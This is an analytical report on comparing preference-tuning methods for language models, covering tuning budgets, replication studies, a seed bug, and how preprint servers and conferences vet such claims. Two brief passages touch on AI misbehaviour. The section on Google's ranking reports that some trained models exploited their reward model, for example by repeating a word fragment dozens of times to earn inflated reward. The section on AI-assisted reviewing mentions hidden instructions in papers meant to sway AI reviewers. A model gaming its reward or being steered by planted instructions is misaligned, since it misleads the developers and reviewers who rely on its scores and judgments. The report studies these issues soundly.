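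A loss described as having no hyperparameters still needs a learning rate, one of the two settings that caused large differences in DPO. Liao and colleagues' automatic margin moves between a minimum and a maximum that someone has to choose. The inventors of a method may also have tried many versions of its formula before publishing one, and a count of hyperparameters doesn't include that search. A paper can legitimately claim that its method is easier to tune, but that claim needs different evidence from the claim that the method produces better models.

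*Show Your Work* (2019) proposes reporting a curve of expected validation performance, the score a developer can expect from the best of $n$ random settings, for every $n$ up to the number actually tried. The curve requires no extra training because it reuses the scores of runs that the developers would otherwise discard.

Suppose a team trains models with DPO and with a new method, trying five random settings for each. DPO scores 12, 14, 15, 16 and 23, and the new method scores 17, 18, 18, 19 and 20. To estimate the best score each method would get from only two settings, the team averages the higher score from every possible pair of that method's runs. It does the same with the highest score from groups of three and four.

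| Settings tried | Expected best score, DPO | Expected best score, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 20.0 |

The new method is the better choice when there is only time for one or two runs, and DPO is better with more. A paper that reported only the best runs would put DPO ahead by 3 points, while one that gave each method a single random setting would put DPO behind by 2.4 on average. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) notes that conclusions can reverse like this as the number of runs grows.

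The estimate at the right-hand end of such a curve can depend on a single run, as it does here, where DPO's whole lead comes from one run that scored 23. The original way of calculating the curve also underestimates scores, because it can count the same run more than once in a group. For DPO with five settings, it would give 20.6 instead of 23.0. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares three estimators, including the unbiased one used in the table. With any of these estimators, the curve describes scores on the tuning data, so the final comparison still needs fresh questions.

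The rules of a competition for training algorithms show how to enforce a fixed tuning budget. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), entrants must submit each algorithm with a single range of settings for all tasks. The organizers draw 20 settings from that range, keep the one that reaches the target fastest on validation data, and score it on test data. They repeat the search five times and take the median, so a single lucky search can't decide the result. Algorithms submitted as needing no tuning fall under separate rules, which effectively allow one attempt.

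## What did controlled comparisons and replications find?

Outsiders can check a published method in three ways. Rerunning the original code shows whether it produces the reported numbers. Reimplementing the method from its description shows whether the reported gain depends on something the description leaves out, such as a software bug. Testing the method on new models or data shows whether the gain appears there too.

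A successful rerun is the weakest evidence that a method is better. If the original developers chose a bad beta for DPO, the rerun will repeat that choice, and DPO will lose by the same margin. The large studies of preference tuning mostly reimplement several methods in one code base and train them on the same data. This removes accidental differences in software and data, but shared settings can still suit one method better than another.

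### Twenty versions of DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did about 240 training runs in one framework, using Qwen 2.5 models that had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. For preference tuning, the models learned from their own attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Li scored them mainly on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Every run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The study took about 235 hours on H100 processors, which Li prices at roughly $705.

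In 100 of the runs, Li compared 20 versions of the DPO loss, including the original, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds each. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8%. With a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, a difference needed a p-value below 0.0026 to be significant, and none of the other versions beat DPO by that standard. ORPO came closest with 53.9%. Its 4.1-point lead had a p-value of 0.013, which would have been significant in a single planned comparison but was not under the Bonferroni correction or Holm's milder one. The only significant difference was between DPO and SimPO, which scored 38.2%, 11.5 points lower.

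Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO, and that the choice of loss is worth only about 1 point. The evidence is too weak for that. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, yet a lead of 4.1 points went undetected. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. For a variant with the same spread, the lead would have to exceed

$$4.30 \times 2.27 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 6.2 \text{ points}$$

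where 4.30 is the cut-off that the t-test requires at this threshold with five runs on each side. The test would usually have missed a real gain of 3 points.

ORPO's lead may also have little to do with preferences. Its loss includes an SFT term, and SFT alone scored 54.4% on this model, more than DPO, IPO, KTO or SimPO.

### A reversal at 7 billion parameters

Li also compared a smaller set of methods on models of four sizes. The last column of this table scores the largest models with a more lenient program for finding the answer in the text:

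| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO is the worst method on the three smaller models and the best on the largest. Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA and most of the others without it, so LoRA could have caused the reversal. To check, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and got nearly the same scores, which makes LoRA an unlikely explanation.

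The scoring program is a more likely explanation for the reversal between SimPO and DPO. The main score comes from a strict program that counts an answer only if the model writes it in the required format. Under a more lenient program, DPO leads and SimPO drops to fourth of five. Format also explains why the 3-billion-parameter models did worse than smaller ones. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% with the strict program and 62.9% with the lenient one. The reversal therefore shows that SimPO's formatting improved with model size, but not that SimPO overtook DPO at mathematics.

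The differences between methods nearly vanished outside the training task. Five methods whose scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. This range is smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.6 points, so it is weak evidence for what Li describes as another reversal in the ranking.

### The bug that disabled the seeds

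After the first experiments, Li discovered that changing the random seed had no effect. The framework did not pass the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data, so the component used its default of 0 every time. As a result, DPO scored exactly 51.18% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with all three seeds. A reader who saw only the standard deviation of zero might have thought the results were unusually stable.

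Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods on that model with three working seeds. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the order of the five methods stayed the same. On the 3-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 16.5% and 12.4% with two working seeds. The scores for the largest models still come from effectively one training run per method. At that size, SimPO leads DPO by 26 problems out of 1,319.

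The bug also affected the comparison of 20 losses. For 12 of them, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, which suggests the five runs were copies. Yet Li reports test scores that vary between seeds for all 20, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 5.1 points. Identical models should give identical scores, because the test always takes the most probable next token. The p-values are hard to trust until someone reruns these experiments with working seeds.

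### SimPO's settings

Li held the settings fixed so that only the loss would vary. Li writes that the 20 variants used their published defaults, but SimPO ran with a margin of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, whereas Meng and colleagues had recommended a beta between 2.0 and 2.5.

The difference matters because the ratio of the two settings determines how large a lead the chosen answer needs. Let $m$ be the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one in average log-probability per token. The SimPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m - \gamma)$, and the chosen answer clears the margin when $m$ exceeds $\gamma/\beta$. With a beta of 2 and a margin of 1, the lead must exceed 0.5, so the chosen answer's tokens must on average be about 1.6 times as probable as the rejected answer's. With Li's settings, the lead must exceed 5, a factor of about 148. Hardly any pair of sensible answers could differ that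 much, so training keeps pushing hard to widen the lead even in pairs the model already ranks correctly.

The study's only significant result may therefore come from a poor setting. The same settings produced the top strict score at 7 billion parameters, so they don't always produce poor results. But Li tested SimPO at a setting its inventors would not have used, so the result is weak evidence of how well SimPO can perform.

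### Tuning eight methods

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned the settings of each of eight methods in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tried at least six beta values per method, usually with three or four learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days in total.

Two of the methods, ORPO and the similar ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), originally combined SFT and preference tuning in one run and had no beta. Gorbatovski and colleagues first gave them a separate SFT stage and removed the SFT term from their losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, these changes raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. Adding the separate stage without removing the SFT term did not help ORPO, which then scored only 13.4%.

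The researchers then added a beta parameter to the ORPO and ASFT losses and tuned it. In a second set-up with more SFT data, this raised ORPO's score by another 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27. The abstract of the paper's first version attributes both gains to the SFT stage and beta together, but they come from beta alone.

These are the results for all eight methods on Llama 3.1 8B at their best settings:

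| Method | Type of loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 28.6% | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 24.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 23.7% | 19.0% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 18.7% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
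| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 16.3% | 13.5% |

ORPO's raw lead over DPO is 4.9 points, but correcting for length reduces it to 1.4 points, which is within the noise. The change in training procedure changed ORPO's score by 9.3 points, far more than the 1.4-point gap between the best and worst pairwise losses. A paper that compared DPO with ORPO in its original form would have attributed to the loss a difference that came mostly from the training procedure.

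The larger gap is between the two types of loss. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's, depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. A pointwise loss pushes each answer's score up or down separately, so it would still push the chosen answer's score up in that case. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that doing this uses up capacity the model needs for harder pairs.

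A permutation test supported the division into pairwise and pointwise methods. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, this one produced the largest gap, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. The gap was unclear on a 3-billion-parameter model, where all eight methods scored between 10.3% and 11.4%, and on an easy summarization task, where seven of the eight won more than 90% of comparisons.

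On Llama 3.1 8B, the hyperparameter search was still uneven, with seven beta values at one learning rate for SimPO and six beta values at three learning rates for DPO. SimPO's best result might have been a little higher with a search as large as DPO's.

### Google's ranking

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) covered more methods than either of these studies: 17 according to its abstract, though its results table has 18. The team, mostly at Google Research, did more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. They tuned each method over a grid of the same size, with three values for each of three settings. Two of the settings were the same ones for every method, and the team chose the third after consulting each method's inventors.

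The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully and harmlessly. A Gemma model with 7 billion parameters compared the best version of each method with the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are six of the results:

| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO, online version | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
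| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) generates several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. REINFORCE is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. Its baseline here is an expected reward that it subtracts, not a competing method. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several answers.

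Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the consistently top-performing methods, but on the second task IPO barely beat the SFT model. With 200 prompts, a win rate of 69% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the test can't show whether GRPO is better than DPO. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that truly won every comparison would score about 70%, so GRPO's 75% must come partly from chance or from mistakes that favoured GRPO.

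Some of the trained models had also learned to exploit the reward model. One answered a request for a summary by repeating a fragment of a word dozens of times. Spangher and colleagues warn that such outputs sometimes earned artificially high rewards. Their ranking is a reasonable guide to which methods to try first on a small model, but the exact order means little.

### PPO against DPO

In Google's study, PPO did worse than DPO on both tasks. But *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO did better in every experiment, from dialogue to competitive programming.

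Their theoretical argument is about answers that the preference pairs don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

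The DPO loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b$, the probability of the second answer, is zero. The loss is therefore just as low if the first answer has a probability of 0.1 and the third, which nobody rated, has 0.9. PPO can't reach this result, because its penalty for diverging from the reference model becomes infinite when the model writes something that the reference model never would.

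Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so the example shows what the DPO loss permits, not what usually happens. Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, in which DPO raised the probability of one answer not covered by the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. On a real safety dataset, they found that DPO improved when the preference data were closer to what the model itself writes.

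Two differences in method help to reconcile Google's study with that of Xu and colleagues. Google ranked an online version of DPO, which collected new preferences during training and so had much less of the problem that Xu and colleagues describe. The two teams also tuned PPO differently. Xu and colleagues found three details crucial: large batches, a reference model that slowly follows the model in training, and rescaling the estimates of how much better each answer was than expected. Google instead varied the learning rate, the penalty weight and the sampling temperature.

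The type of task probably matters too. In programming, tests can check whether an answer works, so a method that generates many new answers gets reliable feedback on them. When the reward model is small and preferences are subjective, generating many new answers gives PPO more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Spangher and colleagues note that earlier work on the Tülu models found PPO only slightly ahead of DPO on several benchmarks. On this evidence, neither method is better in general.

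### Why the rankings differ

The disagreements extend to DPO's close relatives. *PORT* (2024) contains GSM8K results after extensive tuning of each method, while Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, compared DPO with five existing methods on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass over the data. The table gives each method's lead over DPO in percentage points, using length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2:

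| Study | Model and test | IPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PORT* | GSM8K | −2.5 | −4.3 | −3.5 | – |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | +2.6 | +0.7 | +4.1 | −11.5 |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | −2.5 | −3.6 | – | +2.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | +1.4 | – | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | −3.2 | −2.3 | −15.0 | +10.0 |

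Each of the four methods beats DPO in at least one row and loses to it in at least one other. Some of the smaller differences are noise, but the large ones have plausible causes.

ORPO's 15-point deficit probably comes from the starting model. Zhao and colleagues started with a model that had already been through SFT, and ORPO left its score unchanged at 22.9%. This matches what Gorbatovski and colleagues saw when they applied ORPO, with its SFT term, to a model that had already had SFT. In Li's experiments the SFT term may have helped, because SFT on correct solutions was itself a good way to learn school mathematics.

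SimPO's results vary with its settings, and Li's study used settings far from the recommended ones. DPO's settings affect the table just as much, since every number is a lead over DPO. The best beta that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.003, about one thirtieth of the value used for Zephyr.

Changing the training data can reverse a ranking even when the model and the test stay the same. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) compared SimPO and DPO on Mistral-Instruct. On one of AlpacaEval 2's two win rates, SimPO scored 29.0% and DPO 20.5%, but after training on several datasets, SimPO scored 14.5% and DPO 17.0%. SimPO stayed ahead on the other win rate, so the reversal depends on the measure.

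### Gains that held up

Careful comparisons confirmed some improvements. The best supported is the gain from DPO itself on chat benchmarks. In the tuned comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from the SFT model's 10.3% to 26.8%, a much larger gain than any later loss added. Li's study also supports online training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a form of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, 3.6 points above SFT and 8.9 above DPO, with little variation across three seeds. It used about ten times as much compute as SFT for each point gained.

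SimPO also outscored DPO outside the original paper. After one pass over the data, Zhao and colleagues measured 48.0% for SimPO and 38.0% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2. After three passes and further tuning, the scores were 48.4% and 43.7%. SimPO's lead shrank from 10 points to 4.7 because DPO improved more.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the changes in more than ten newer methods into seven components, tested whether each one helped, and combined three of them in RainbowPO. Replacing DPO's loss with IPO's squared loss or adding a margin lowered the average score, as did adding an SFT term to length-normalized DPO. Choosing training answers by rejection sampling helped DPO slightly but hurt length-normalized DPO.

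One is length normalization, as in SimPO. Another is a mixture of DPO's reference model and SimPO's margin. If $\ell(y)$ is an answer's average log-probability per token, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes

$$\beta\bigl[\ell_\theta(y_c)-\ell_\theta(y_r)\bigr] - \alpha\beta\bigl[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_c)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_r)\bigr] - (1-\alpha)\gamma$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives length-normalized DPO, and setting it to 0 gives SimPO. Values in between did better than either. The remaining component, contextual scaling, works like a separate beta for each pair, and is larger when the reference model's next-token predictions are more certain.

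They added the components one at a time to DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, along with a change to how the learning rate rises at the start of training. Two judges scored the results:

| Version | GPT-4 judge | Llama 3 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 57.8% |
| With length normalization | 44.3% | 61.4% |
| And the mixed reference | 47.5% | 61.9% |
| And the new learning-rate schedule | 48.5% | 63.4% |
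| And contextual scaling | 51.7% | 63.9% |

The full method beat tuned SimPO by 3.3 points with one judge and 3.0 with the other, which is good evidence that the gain isn't a quirk of one judge. But the two methods tied after only one pass over the data. Removing the mixed reference raised the score by 0.7 points with the Llama judge, which conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that every component is necessary.

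The result also rests on one model and one benchmark, and the researchers chose at least some of the settings by their benchmark scores, which favours the method with the most settings to choose. The reported margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The combination is probably better than DPO for this model, but its lead may be smaller on other models or benchmarks.

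### From one model family to another

*Spurious Rewards* shows the risk of generalizing from a single family of models. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reported accuracy but often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Part of the gain on Qwen may come from the understated starting score that Chandak and colleagues criticized, but that would not make the result safer to generalize.

According to the paper, training brought out a habit the Qwen model already had. The model often solved problems by writing code without running it, and usually did well when it did. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%, even with useless rewards. A model without this habit has nothing comparable for training to bring out. Someone who tested only on Qwen could easily have credited the reward with an ability that came from pretraining.

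The experiment used reinforcement learning, but preference tuning can also strengthen tendencies that differ between model families. Li tested only Qwen models, Spangher and colleagues only Gemma, and Zhao and colleagues only Llama. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated their chat experiments on Mistral 7B, where every pairwise method again beat every pointwise one. On mathematics with two Qwen models, the pairwise methods matched or exceeded the others. In the chat experiments, however, the method with the highest length-controlled win rate changed from ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B to IPO on Mistral.

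## What do conferences, journals and preprint servers check?

Most of the controlled comparisons above appeared a year or more after the methods they tested. In the meantime, the moderators of a preprint server had usually decided whether to post each new paper, and the reviewers of a conference or journal had usually decided whether to accept it. Both groups judge a paper by reading it, and the rules don't require them to train a model, run the code or recompute a score.

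| Stage | What people read | What someone runs | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint server | The submission, for subject and scholarly standards | Software that flags doubtful submissions | Every result |
| Conference review | Nine pages and a checklist, with an optional appendix | The code, if a reviewer chooses to | The training runs, the tuning and the scores |
| Author response | Written replies to the reviews | New experiments, by the authors themselves | The new results |
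| Reproducibility study | The paper and any public code | The experiments behind selected claims | Whatever the study leaves out |

### Posting a preprint

arXiv, the largest preprint server, relies on volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in their subjects. Before a paper goes online, they check that it contains original research, belongs in its category and meets scholarly standards of language and layout. They can decline a paper that lacks novelty or misrepresents data. But moderation is not peer review. A table in which a new method beats DPO by six points gives a moderator no reason to object, whether or not anyone tuned DPO's beta. Once posted, the paper is part of the permanent record, and a failed replication is not a ground for removing it.

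arXiv's moderators have more and more to read. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold over those last two years (Avasthi, 2026).

AI tools drive much of this growth. arXiv lets authors use them if they disclose it, but has complained about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several papers (Gault 2026, 404 Media). Preference-tuning studies are easy to split, since a team can test one set of trained models on several benchmarks and write a paper about each. Submissions that arXiv holds back for a closer look have increased even faster than rejections. arXiv's Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that this puts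 "a major strain" on staff and volunteers.

arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions. In late 2025 it began to require prior peer review for review articles and position papers in computer science. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, and in May arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. Some suspended authors must then get papers through peer review elsewhere before arXiv will take their work, typically three of them.

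Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three in process at once. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Avasthi objects that it ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare, when a researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

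Submissions did not slow in the first month of the author cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, up 4.4% from September, compared with an average monthly increase of just under 3% over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the cap, but even if it reduced the number of papers, it would not show which of the remaining ones had a fair baseline.

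### What conference reviewers read

Authors can submit a paper to a conference before or after posting it as a preprint. The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) limits the text to nine pages, not counting references, a checklist and an appendix of any length. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material. In its formatting instructions, NeurIPS calls the appendix "optional reading" and tells authors to keep critical experiments out of it.

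The most revealing details of a preference-tuning paper, the betas and learning rates tried for each baseline, usually go in the appendix, which reviewers may skip. The results table goes in the nine pages of main text.

Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 means "fairly confident", and its description includes "Math/other details were not carefully checked". Only a 5 requires careful checking. A paper can therefore be accepted on the recommendations of reviewers who say they did not check the details carefully. This may be unavoidable, but few people who later cite the paper will know it.

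The rules also limit which baselines reviewers can insist on. For the 2026 conference, a paper that appeared online after March 1 counts as contemporaneous, so reviewers generally can't reject a submission because it compares badly with that newer work, though authors should still make the comparison where feasible. The limit is fair to authors, who can't rerun everything each time a preprint appears. But by the time the conference takes place, newer methods may already outperform the one that leads a paper's results table.

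### Code, error bars and hyperparameters

NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code but doesn't require it. According to its checklist, papers "cannot be rejected simply for not including code" unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Authors must still give readers some reasonable way to reproduce the results, such as a full description of a new algorithm.

When authors upload code, the conference does not vet it. The handbook warns reviewers that the code may contain security vulnerabilities and advises them to run it only in an isolated environment. Uploads are limited to 100 megabytes, but a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a reviewer who wants to test the trained model needs another way to get it. Repeating a training run like Zephyr's would also require a cluster of graphics processors.

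NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and justify each answer in a sentence or two. A "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. One acceptable justification is that "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive". This is often true, but allowing it means the conference can accept a paper whose lead over DPO comes from one run of each method.

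Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticizes the error-bar guidance, which tells authors, for example, to avoid symmetric bars that would extend to impossible values such as negative error rates. He sees such rules as arbitrary conditions for approval and says nobody has explained whether they make papers better. He has a point about the details, but readers still need to know whether a method's lead would hold up in another run.

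Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors who release research artifacts should make the hyperparameters accessible, along with the code and model weights. Language-processing venues have asked for more. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* covered the number of training runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter and how authors chose the final values. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several such venues, bases its current checklist partly on the one in *Show Your Work*. Checklist answers would let a reader see that a new method had 24 attempts and DPO had five, but they would not oblige authors to give both methods the same number.

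Published papers suggest that reviewers rarely insist on careful tuning. In the survey of LoRA variants, 46 of the 64 papers used a single learning rate. Only ten of the 64 came from outside the major conferences and journals, so at least 36 of the remaining 54, or two thirds, passed review without a search over the learning rate, the most important setting.

### Author response

Authors can reply to the reviews, and the reviewers and the area chair (who oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends decisions) can ask further questions. This exchange is the best opportunity to catch a weak baseline, because a reviewer can ask how DPO performs with the same hyperparameter search as the new method, and the authors can run the experiment.

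NeurIPS does not let authors revise the paper or the supplement during the response period, but they can reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters, without attachments. If reviewers ask for code, authors can send the area chair an anonymous link. Replies may include new results, but the decision is still based on the original submission. NeurIPS also reminds reviewers in its handbook that authors may not have the computing power for large experiments at short notice.

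Reviewers therefore see a new DPO baseline only as a few numbers typed into a text box. The authors have a strong incentive to stop tuning DPO once it scores a little below their own method, and nobody else sees the runs. If the paper is accepted, the authors get a tenth page and are expected to update the text in response to the reviews.

NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion of every accepted paper. These can be more informative than the paper itself for someone deciding whether to try a method, because they show which baselines reviewers doubted and how the authors replied. If a paper is rejected, its authors can choose whether to make its reviews and discussion public, but any preprint stays online either way.

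### How consistent reviewers are

In 2021, NeurIPS tested how consistent its reviewing was by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of those papers, and about half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had repeated the process. An experiment in 2014 had a similar outcome.

Those two figures are consistent because conferences reject most papers. If each committee accepts 46 of 200 papers and they disagree on 46, each has accepted 23 papers that the other rejected, which is half of its list. If both had picked 46 papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 71, so reviewers agree much more than they would by chance. But the experiment measured only whether reviewers agree. Two committees can both accept a paper whose gain comes entirely from a badly tuned baseline, because neither would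 have rerun the baseline to check it.

The workload has grown since then. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when the conference had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, or about 13 papers per area chair. If each paper gets four reviews, the average reviewer has to write more than four. The program chairs acknowledge that growth on this scale makes the process noisier. One ICML area chair, leimao, reports in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026) that he had 16 papers, more than in any earlier year, and worked on them at weekends.

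### Reviews written with AI

Some reviewers now use language models for part of their work. ICLR 2026 received over 75,000 reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that an analysis by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, drew attention to AI-written reviews among them. ICLR responded by repeating its policy of rejecting papers if there is "concrete evidence" of unauthorized and undisclosed AI use.

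ICLR (2026) explains in a retrospective that it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classed a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs weighed this flag alongside other signs of a poor review, such as extreme brevity. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written reviews, one detector alone would wrongly flag about 750 out of 75,000. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag the same review only seven or eight times. Real detectors probably share some errors, so the true number would be higher.

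ICLR also took action on papers with invented references. These are among the few kinds of false content in a paper that anyone can detect without computing power, by looking up the reference. Checking a reported score, such as DPO's 15.1, does require computing power.

ICML offered two policies for reviewers in 2026, one prohibiting language models and one allowing them for purposes such as understanding the paper. NeurIPS is running a randomized trial. According to NeurIPS, reviewers work without AI on some papers and can use a language model inside the reviewing website on others, with either minimal or more structured guidance. They may not use any other model.

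This kind of help can make a review more thorough, for example by finding a number in the appendix that contradicts the main text. It also creates a new version of the LLM-judge problem, because a paper can be written to score better with an AI reviewer without containing better evidence, just as a model can be tuned to score better with an LLM judge without improving. NeurIPS prohibits hidden instructions meant to sway an AI reviewer but acknowledges a gray zone in which authors adjust their wording so that a language model will rate the paper more favorably.

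### The reproducibility track

Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR 2018 as a small community experiment in which participants picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. University courses built their teaching around it. The organizers later moved its publications to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open reviews and no fixed deadlines, and held the challenge's first conference of its own at Princeton in 2025. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announced that the challenge would be an official conference track for the first time, at the meeting in Sydney from December 6 to 13, 2026.

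TMLR does the main review for the reproducibility challenge. A study qualifies only if the journal accepts it as is or with minor revisions. A committee from the challenge then does a light check that the study suits the track. Accepted studies are presented at NeurIPS as a poster or talk but don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The organizers say that a careful study that fails to reproduce a result is as valuable as one that confirms it. They also welcome studies that try a method on new datasets or models, the kind of test that showed SimPO's results differed between models.

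The track addresses an incentive problem. Conference reviewers tend to reward new methods and record scores, and a researcher who spends months finding that a new loss does no better than tuned DPO has neither. The track offers publication in a respected journal and a place at NeurIPS, which make the effort easier to justify.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* asks for studies of papers that top conferences and journals published from 2025 onward, which leaves out much of the work that matters for preference tuning. NeurIPS published DPO in 2023, so a new study of the original paper would not qualify. A test of a method that exists only as a preprint would not qualify either, although a training library may already include the method. Even for these studies, sharing code is "strongly recommended" but not mandatory, so a reader may have to trust the replication as they would the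 original.

### The proposal for a refutations track

A claim can mislead readers even if its numbers reproduce. Rerunning RLAIF-V, for example, would confirm its lower hallucination rate, but Lee needed a separate analysis to show how much of the gain early stopping could match. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want conferences to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track for such work, covering faulty assumptions and misleading interpretations as well as failed replications.

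Some errors outlast peer review. In one case, a new optimizer, an algorithm that updates a model's weights during training, appeared to beat a widely used one because the older optimizer had been badly tuned. The researcher who found this out said publicly that the field would not value a paper about it, and never documented it outside Twitter.

Another example comes from the early work on RLHF. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) gave a formula for how far this moves the model's output from its original distribution:

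$$D = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula is only an upper bound, but later studies used it as though it were exact. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of four answers changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives log 4 − 0.75, or about 0.64. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no study that has checked whether the correction changes the original results.

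A journal can publish a correction or force a retraction. Conferences generally have no editors who can do either after acceptance, so the original authors decide whether to correct or retract a paper. Critics can leave public comments on ICLR papers, but few people read them. They can also write a blog post, as Chandak and colleagues did about understated baseline scores, but blog posts are not independently reviewed. One critique in the online journal *Distill* has received 2% as many citations as the paper it disputes.

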